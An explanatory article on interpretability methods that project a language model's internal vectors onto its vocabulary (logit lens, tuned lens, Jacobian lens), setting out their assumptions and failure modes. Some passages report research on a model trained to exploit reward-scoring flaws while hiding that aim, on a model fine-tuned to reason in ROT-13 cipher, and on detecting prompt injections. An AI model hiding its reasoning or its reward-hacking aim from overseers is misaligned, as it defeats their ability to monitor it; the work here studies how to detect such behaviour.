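# Interpretability methods that read a model through its word vocabulary, and where they fail

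## How a language model turns numbers into words, and what reading them back assumes

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. People cannot read a list of four thousand numbers, but the model already has machinery for turning a vector into words, which it uses to write text. Many interpretability tools apply this machinery to a vector from the middle of the computation and return the words that score highest for it. A related group of tools scores each piece of the prompt by how much it contributed to the answer.

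Translating a model's internal vectors into words is useful because a vector may hold something the model never writes. For example, the sentence "The boundary around an object whose gravity traps light is the" should continue with "event horizon". A model that gets this right has probably identified the object as a black hole along the way, although "black hole" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave a slightly longer version of the sentence to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and translated a vector from layer 24 into words. "Black" ranked eighth. Whether this counts as finding "black hole" inside the model depends on how the translation works and what it assumes.

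### From text to vectors

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens. Each token is an entry in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of text pieces (words, parts of words, symbols). Vocabularies commonly hold between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), and in mostly English text a token averages about four bytes, or roughly four letters. The exact cuts differ from model to model, so we assume for illustration that each of the eleven words in the black-hole prompt is common enough to have its own token.

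Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from very small pieces, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. It chooses entries by frequency, not meaning. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, says that until recently language models could not count the *r*'s in "strawberry" because they received the word as chunks rather than letters.

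The model then replaces each token with a vector by looking up its row in an embedding matrix, $W_E$, which has one row of numbers for each token. In Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, each row has 4,096 numbers. The eleven tokens of the prompt become eleven vectors, and the computation involves no tokens until the very end.

Each position in the prompt now carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer of the model reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both add their result to the stream and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

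$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the two terms in the bracket are the outputs of layer $k$'s blocks. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. Researchers call the vector at any one layer and position an activation. At the last position of the black-hole prompt, the stream begins as the embedding of the word "the", which contains almost no information about astronomy. By the top layer it has to produce "event". In between, attention has to bring in everything the model needs from "boundary", "gravity" and "light".

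### The one vector with an exact reading

To get a word out, the model uses a second matrix, the unembedding matrix or $W_U$, which also has one row per token. It normalises the final vector and multiplies it by each row in turn. The product for token $w$ is that token's logit, a raw score:

$$z_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\mathrm{final}})$$

where $u_w$ is the row for $w$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With made-up numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5 for "event", 3 for "surface" and 2 for "edge" give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs again, this time, one hopes, to get "horizon".

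Reading the final vector this way involves no interpretation because it repeats the model's own calculation with the same matrix. Training has fitted the vector and the matrix to each other. In a standard transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, the final vector has no other use. This reading gives only the probabilities for the next token, so it doesn't show what the model would write after "event".

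A vector from a middle layer has the same number of entries as the final one, so $W_U$ can also multiply it to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. This is called vocabulary projection, and the resulting ranked list of tokens is a readout. The logit lens is the simplest form of vocabulary projection. Even a vector of random noise produces a readout with a top ten, so the appearance of words does not prove that the vector contains meaningful information.

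Intermediate vectors aren't guaranteed to be readable as words, because training optimizes only the model's output tokens. An intermediate vector can be any arrangement of numbers that the later layers can use. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of one such readout, describes intermediate states as "computational, but not directly verbal".

There is still some reason to expect readable words in the middle layers. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so what layer 10 adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. If $W_U$ will use that contribution directly to compute the word scores, it already points in a direction that affects them. But later layers can also transform what layer 10 added and write the result in a different direction. In that case, layer 10's contribution was an input to those layers rather than an early version of the output. The same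 vector can contain both kinds of contribution.

### Four assumptions behind a readout

Treating "black" in eighth place as evidence about the model's reasoning relies on four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

*Shared coordinates* is the assumption that intermediate vectors use the same directions that $W_U$ reads. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this assumption as the main weakness of vocabulary projection. To see how it can fail, suppose the residual stream has just two numbers, and $W_U$ scores "event" by the first and "apple" by the second. Layer 10 represents the idea of an event as (0, 1). A later layer adds (1, −1), which leaves (1, 0), and the model correctly outputs "event". Projecting the layer-10 vector would give "apple". The architecture allows this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the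 residual stream favours one axis over another, so a concept may lie along any direction.

The common symptom is gibberish from early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe direct projection as uninterpretable. Coordinates also seem to change near the final layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gave twelve models the same words whole and split in two, and measured how well the similarity of the two resulting vectors predicted agreement in the next token. The prediction improved with depth, peaked around the second-to-last layer, and dropped sharply at the final layer. They attribute the drop to the final layer reshaping the stream for next-token prediction.

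The *single-token name* assumption is that the concept of interest has its own token. "Black hole" doesn't have one, because $W_U$ has separate rows for "black" and "hole". The "black" that Gong and colleagues found would look the same if the model had been going to produce "black coffee". Averaging the two rows does not help, because "hole black" would have the same average.

Many English words have no single token of their own. Busigin and Pinter merged three English word lists into 338,850 distinct forms and found that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 7,521 of them (about 2%) as one token, while Gemma-2-2B's encodes 28,006 (about 8%). The list includes many rare words, so the share in ordinary prose is far higher, but readers would especially want a precise readout for specialised vocabulary. The problem can be worse in other languages. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where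 To Find Them*, cite a finding that the same content takes up to fifteen times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

This is awkward because the model itself is not confined to single tokens. Busigin and Pinter split "poor" into "po" and "or" and found that, near the top of Llama-2-7B, the vector at the second piece closely resembled the vector for the intact word (a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction). For "error", split into "err" and "or", the similarity was only 0.48, so the model does not always reassemble the word. When it does, it can hold one vector for the whole word, and presumably it does the same for words that have no row in $W_U$. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use concepts that no human language names.

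*Readable units* is the assumption that the entries in the input and output lists mean something to a person. This is only mostly true, even for text. Byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens from shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found such leftover "junk" fragments in vocabularies, along with tokens for single bytes. Some tokens contain only part of a character. An emoji, for example, takes four bytes, and a token may cover two of them. A readout with such an entry at the top is useless to a reader, as is an attribution (a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output) that gives a high score to a stray byte instead of "gravity".

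Outside text the assumption comes under much more strain, and the difference between discrete and continuous inputs and outputs starts to matter. A discrete input or output is an entry from a finite list. A continuous one can be any vector, or any number in a range, and has no list behind it. Text is discrete at both ends. Other material enters and leaves in other ways:

- An image usually enters as visual tokens, continuous vectors that a separate vision network computes from patches of the picture and that take the place of word embeddings.
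- Sound enters either as continuous vectors from an audio network or as codec tokens, discrete codes for short slices of sound, and a model that speaks can write codec tokens for a decoder to turn back into a waveform.
- A robot command leaves either as action tokens, each a discrete code for part of a movement, or as continuous numbers from an extra output network.
- A latent thought leaves the top of the model as a vector and goes straight back in as the next input, without the model choosing a token.

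"Visual token" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since it doesn't correspond to any vocabulary entry. Discrete units aren't necessarily readable either. A codec token has a number in a list, and $W_U$ can score it if the model generates audio, but code 417 has no meaning in English. Projecting a continuous vector onto the word list still returns words, even if none of them fits.

The last assumption, *use*, is that the model goes on to use what can be read out of a vector. A classifier might be able to tell from a middle layer that "light" in the black-hole prompt is a noun and not an adjective, but later layers may not need this fact. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover". They also warn that the classifier might be detecting a word's frequency, which correlates with its part of speech, rather than grammar. Likewise, a readout may find "black" in the vector even if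 it plays no part in producing "event".

Three other tools come up repeatedly with this problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. Steering means adding a vector to activations to change what the model does. Activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another run and watching how the output changes. A probe, like a readout, shows only that information is present, but steering and patching change the computation, so they can give evidence about whether the model uses that information.

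The split words show what patching adds. Busigin and Pinter patched the output of an early attention block from the run on "po" plus "or" into the run on "err" plus "or", and did the same for thousands of similar pairs. The model's top next-token prediction then matched its prediction for the intact donor word ("poor" in this example) in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Patching from an unrelated word gave 3.9%. The model therefore uses what that block writes, at least in part, which a ranked list of tokens could not have established.

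If only the shared-coordinates assumption fails, a better map may be enough to repair the readout. In the two-number example, swapping the numbers before applying $W_U$ turns "apple" back into "event". In a real model, one could try to learn or calculate a matrix that does the equivalent for each layer. But a change of coordinates does not give "black hole" a row in $W_U$ or give code 417 a meaning in English, and it cannot show that later layers relied on the information in the readout. Those failures may need a different kind of method.

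## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the simplest vocabulary projection. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and does not correct for changes of coordinates between layers. The tuned lens adds a learned map before the normalisation. This fixes several faults of the logit lens but creates a new problem for anyone looking for intermediate steps.

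### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

To use the logit lens, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and saves the residual-stream vector $h_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$, at each position. Each saved vector then goes through the model's output step:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The method gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary and needs no training. Researchers usually print the top token from each vector in a grid of positions and layers to show how the readout changes with depth.

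The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The version in the post has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. On part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers produced either nonsense or words that were at least the right part of speech. The middle layers produced plausible continuations, and the last layers refined them. After "aut", for example, the readout was "oreceptor" in early layers and "oregressive" in later ones (the text said "autoregressive"). After "model with 175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma and was never the correct word, "billion".

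nostalgebraist had expected early layers to resemble the input and late ones the output, with a gradual handover in between. Instead the readouts looked more like the output from the first layer onwards. A later addition to the post softened this finding, because input tokens often kept a fairly high rank, in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000.

### Why it works at all

A model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and still yield only gibberish under the logit lens. Each layer could first rotate its vector arbitrarily, and the next layer could account for the rotation. The intermediate vectors would keep all their information but would no longer line up with $W_U$.

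nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real transformers tend not to do this. The first is the residual connection: because layers only add to the stream, leaving its contents alone takes no effort, while rotating them has to be learned. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that most training runs include. One layer with a weight of 4 costs 16, while four layers with a weight of 1 each cost 4 in total. The penalty therefore favours many small changes over one large change.

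Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show exactly what the logit lens leaves out. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream, the model's true logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. After the last layer nothing remains to be added, so the readout is exact. One layer earlier it omits a single update, and halfway down it omits half of the network. This is why the lens works best in late layers.

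The same group also tested whether each layer improves the model's prediction. On Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, they compared each layer's update with the direction that would most quickly reduce the model's prediction error. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly in that direction in at least 95% of cases. The overlap was far larger than chance but still small, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05, so much of each update may do something other than directly improve the next-token prediction. They also found that deleting any single layer except the first barely hurt the model, which suggests that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates.

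### Paris and Rome

A small example shows what can go wrong. Take a model with three tokens and vectors of three numbers, and ignore normalisation. The rows of $W_U$ are:

- Paris: (1, 0, 0)
- Rome: (0, 1, 0)
- the: (−1, −1, 0)

A middle layer produces the vector (0, 2, 5). Multiplying it by each row gives logits of 0 for Paris, 2 for Rome and −2 for "the". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02, so the logit lens returns Rome.

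Now suppose the remaining layers always rotate the first two coordinates by a quarter turn, so that (0, 2) becomes (2, 0). The final vector is (2, 0, 5), and the model assigns Paris a probability of 0.87. The lens's readout gave no sign of this, because its 0.87 for Rome measured how well the middle vector lined up with one row of $W_U$, not how likely the model was to output Rome.

The third coordinate has no effect on the lens's readout because all three rows have a zero there, so changing the 5 to 500 would change nothing. Later layers could still use that number, for instance to determine whether to rotate the other two. In a real model, $W_U$ has many more rows than the vector has entries, so almost every direction affects the readout at least slightly, but the effect can easily be too small to put a word in the top ten.

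Information can also be at a different position. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the final position, where it made the prediction, the word ranked low until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank as an input token. One explanation is that the model stored the word there and retrieved it only in the late layers. A reader who looked only at the middle layers of the final position would have concluded that the model had not detected the repetition.

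### Where the logit lens breaks down

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues report that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It also did badly on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of those two models, the top token was often the input token, which a reader who knows only GPT-2 would mistake for a prediction of the next token.

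Even where the lens's readouts look sensible, they favour some tokens more than the model does. To measure this bias, the same researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. A divergence of four bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, on a geometric average. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

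Systematic bias in the logit lens undermines the popular description of its readouts as a belief that changes as evidence comes in. nostalgebraist used similar language, writing of what GPT "believes" after each step of processing. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational belief should not move in a direction one can predict beforehand. If the lens at layer 10 always gives too little probability to a certain word, anyone who knows this can predict that the word's probability will rise in later layers. At least part of the change from layer to layer then comes from the lens.

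They trace the logit lens's problems to two causes. First, the lens replaces the later updates with zero, but those updates may be far from zero on average, in which case $W_U$ is applied to a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. Second, the same information takes different forms at different depths, which is called representational drift. To measure drift, they compared the covariance matrices of activations at different layers of Pythia 12B, which record which coordinates tend to vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, often with an especially sharp change at the final layer. The drift remained after the researchers removed a few coordinates whose very high variance complicated the comparison.

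### Learning the missing map

The tuned lens addresses both causes. For each layer it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and applies them before the ordinary logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A map of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is an affine map. The constant stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix corrects for drift. In the Paris and Rome model, the right matrix is

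$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with $b = 0$. It turns (0, 2, 5) into (2, 0, 5), and the readout becomes Paris.

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\big\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

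The maps are trained to match the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, rather than the word that came next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not push the lens to learn facts about language that the model lacks. They started each map as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

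They judged the result by perplexity, which expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. Across the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its scores varied less from model to model. It also worked on BLOOM, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it had far less token bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. The loss was smaller where the layers' covariance matrices were more similar (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the idea that much of what the maps corrected was drift.

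Low perplexity shows only that the lens predicts the model's output well. To test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, the researchers searched the residual stream for the directions with the most influence on the lens. They erased each direction by setting it to its average value, and measured how much this changed the outputs of the lens and the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from a different text and compared the resulting changes in the two outputs. The changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

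These tests rule out a lens that relies on information the model doesn't use. They don't show that the word in the readout describes what the layer has computed, because a direction can affect whether the model answers "Paris" without representing Paris.

An experiment in the same paper raises a related doubt about how much the words contribute. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input, from how the tuned lens's predictions changed across layers. With Pythia 12B, this method detected them perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a baseline that measured only how unusual a middle-layer vector was, without translating it into tokens, did as well or better on most of the nine.

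No affine map can fully reproduce the layers it replaces, because it applies the same transformation to every input, while those layers respond differently to different inputs. For example, an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) may write something that favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which uses lenses to score heads, notes that such a head gets a low score with either lens.

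### A lens that skips to the answer

The more serious objection is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide intermediate steps. Suppose the vector is again (0, 2, 5), but the prompt asks for Rome's twin city. This time the middle layer does represent Rome, and the later layers look up its twin, Paris. The logit lens correctly finds Rome, but the tuned lens still returns Paris, hiding the step a reader wanted to see. The training objective does not distinguish this case from the earlier one, where returning Paris corrected an error.

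Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) anticipated this problem in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which tested whether Llama-2, trained on text that is about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The model correctly answered 花, but the logit lens showed "flower" in the intermediate layers. Across many such prompts, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability spiked in the last five layers. The researchers chose not to use the tuned lens because training it to match the Chinese output would "optimize away" the English signal.

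They thought "flower" appeared because the middle layers hold a concept in coordinates that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not because the model first translates into English. The readout alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that English words also appear before the final word in newer models, for example "vegetables" before the Dutch "groenten" in Llama-3.1-70B. This happened most often in Gemma-2-27B and less often in Aya-23-35B, which is more multilingual.

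*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, provides direct evidence that the tuned lens skips steps. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was Mars. The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" in the earlier layers, then Mars, then red. The tuned lens showed "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and Mars appeared only lower down the list, if at all. They attribute this to the tuned lens picking up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and from then on returning the most likely token of that kind.

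Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and counted how often each lens placed the concept among its top tokens. The tuned lens came last, behind the logit lens and their own Jacobian lens. It recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, because a lens that anticipates the next token tends to show that token instead of the concept. Some caution is warranted because Gurnee and colleagues were comparing their own method with rivals, but Wendler and colleagues had predicted the effect two years earlier from the tuned lens's training objective alone.

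When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its readouts became almost identical to the logit lens's. The matrix had learned almost nothing in these early layers, and nearly all of the improvement came from the constant, which is the same for every prompt.

This complicates a finding by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025). *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to four open models and found that very common tokens dominate the early readouts. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top readouts, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned nearly 80% of these early readouts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them. But a lens that extracted nothing from the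 vector would also produce common tokens, because they are the best guess without any information about the prompt. It is therefore hard to tell whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens. Gupta and colleagues tested variations of the lens and maintain that the readouts do reflect the contents of early layers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the bias measurement comes from a different and much newer model. An obvious next test would be to remove the constant from the lenses that Gupta and colleagues used.

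Their results for deeper layers are better supported, because they checked them without the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed that the valid options (A, B, C and D) reached the top of the ranking by about the middle of the network, though their order kept changing in later layers. The researchers then patched an activation from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late layer. This change happened at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown the valid options reaching the top of the ranking.

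*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) also supports the tuned lens, based on transformers built from units designed to be interpretable. In the middle of these networks, the plain projection was unreadable, but a tuned lens for each layer made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier. The models were custom-built, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary ones. It also doesn't answer the objection, because seeing something earlier helps only if it is the step the layer is working on and not the final answer.

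### Does the logit lens miss things or invent them?

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives partial evidence about which kind of error is more common with the plain logit lens. The study used the lens to judge whether a model had already settled on an answer at each step of its written reasoning, and compared the results with those of Patchscopes, a method that has a model put an activation into words. Over 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed about 75% of the time in both the middle and the final layers. Whenever they disagreed in the middle layers, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not.

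The study concludes that the lens is conservative. That is plausible, but a method that gave a positive result at almost every step would produce the same one-sided pattern, so the conclusion depends on how reliable Patchscopes is. The study also tested for only one known answer at a time, so it has little bearing on scanning a top-ten list for anything interesting, where it is much easier to find a meaning that isn't there.

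### Recovering reasoning written in cipher

The logit lens has had one notable success with text that people can't read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers worry that this reasoning could drift into a private code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) deliberately trained a model to reason in code. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on 85,500 examples to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and still answer in English.

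They then asked it 50 questions that each took two intermediate steps. One described the first American woman in space and asked for the capital of her birth state, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% correctly. While the model wrote its reasoning in cipher, the logit lens often returned the English for the word it was writing. The probability of the correct English token peaked around layer 58. This result is like the flower example, with ROT-13 in place of Chinese. A tuned lens trained on this model would presumably have returned pieces of cipher.

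To reconstruct whole passages, Fang and Marks took the top token at each position and dropped repeats. A small Llama model rewrote the resulting string as readable English, and a larger one graded the rewrite's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Passages reconstructed from layer 58 received far higher grades than those from layer 40, and keeping only the tokens with high scores raised the grades further. For a question about the US president in 1905, the filtered string included "find out where Roosevelt was born" and ended with Albany, the correct answer.

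In that string, the year appears only as "190", because the tokenizer splits 1905 in two, and Taft appears as "Ta". The string also contains "McKin", presumably the start of McKinley, Roosevelt's predecessor, whom the written reasoning never mentions. "McKin" is a mistake as a translation, but it might also be a candidate that the model computed and did not write. People use the lens to find such candidates, and the grading scheme doesn't distinguish them from mistakes.

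The method needed no knowledge of the cipher, but Fang and Marks used the true translations to find that layer 58 worked best. Someone facing an unknown code would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by checking which one gives coherent text. The rewriting model may also have filled gaps with plausible guesses. The larger limitation, which Fang and Marks acknowledge, is that light fine-tuning on translated English probably left the model's English representations in place and only added the cipher on top. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not be built on English representations at all.

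### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to explain why language models miscount letters. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always output 1.

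Probes, rather than the lens, showed that the correct count was nevertheless present inside the models. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the count, and tested it on unseen words. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly.

The lens supplied the second half of the story. For about 100 wrong answers, the researchers followed the gap between the probability of the answer the model gave and the probability of the correct one:

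$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

The gap widened mainly at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the final layer accounted for about 9% of probability mass, the final MLP for 8%, and the MLP before it for 4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the effect, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

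I think that conclusion goes further than the lens measurements can support. They come only from wrong answers, so the gap had to be positive by the end, and the measurements could only show where it appeared. The gap is also close to zero whenever the lens gives almost no probability to either number, which could easily happen in layers where the lens works poorly. A sudden jump at the final layer could then mean that the correct answer was pushed down, or merely that the digits first became readable there. Some of the information may also never have reached the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, since probe accuracy there fell below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B.

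Activation patching gives the suppression account some independent support. The researchers patched in activations from a prompt with a different count and measured how far this restored that prompt's answer. Patching one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the result 10–15% worse, as expected from a suppressing component, though a single head in one model is a small part of the effect they describe.

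## The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens can skip intermediate steps because its training rewards predicting the model's output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also applies one matrix per layer before the unembedding, but researchers calculate that matrix by measuring how a small change to a middle-layer vector changes the final one, rather than training it to predict anything. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also made the larger claim that language models keep a small set of word-like representations which they use to report on themselves and to reason. The lens could work well even if that claim is wrong.

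### Averaging the effect of a nudge

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry records how much one number in an output vector changes when one number in an input vector changes slightly. Here the input is the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or any later one, since attention can carry a change forward. The J-lens averages these slopes:

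$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. The resulting matrix goes in front of the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which in effect assumes that a small change at layer $\ell$ reaches the final layer unaltered.

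The slopes from a single prompt would mix a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word with the vector's effect in that particular prompt. Averaging over contexts keeps mostly the general tendency. In the Paris and Rome model, the middle vector was (0, 2, 5), and for a question about Rome's twin city the later layers turned Rome into Paris. Suppose they do this in one context out of ten and leave the vector unchanged in the other nine. The average Jacobian is then $0.9I + 0.1A$, where $A$ is the quarter-turn matrix. This average maps the vector to (0.2, 1.8, 5), and the readout is Rome, with a probability of about 0.82. If the later layers instead rotate the coordinates in every context, the average is $A$ itself and the readout is Paris, which is also correct.

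A tuned lens can still go wrong in the first case. If the third coordinate happened to be large on twin-city questions, the lens's map could learn to favour Paris whenever that coordinate was large. The J-lens gives weight to a coordinate only if changing it changes the output.

The method is still an approximation, because a slope describes a small change and the lens multiplies it by the whole vector. Fitting the lens also takes one backward pass per prompt for every number in the vector, although each readout then takes only one matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found that fitting on ten prompts was enough for the lens to beat both older lenses at finding intermediate steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their default lens for that model stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

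### What appears in the readouts

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. In the J-lens readouts, the result of each step reached the top rank in the order the calculation requires, with 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the J-lens recovered more of these concepts than the logit lens on every set. The margin was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and much larger for multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and typos. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed the intermediate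 steps.

They also tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during training, and to hide this aim. Even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's response. The lens never showed either word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model. But the researchers testing the lens knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

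### Swapping one word for another

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token. Researchers can therefore use the lens to edit an activation as well as read it. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

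Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it now contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it answered 6.

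On 50 two-step questions, such swaps moved the corresponding answer into first place in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might already contain a little "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "eight".

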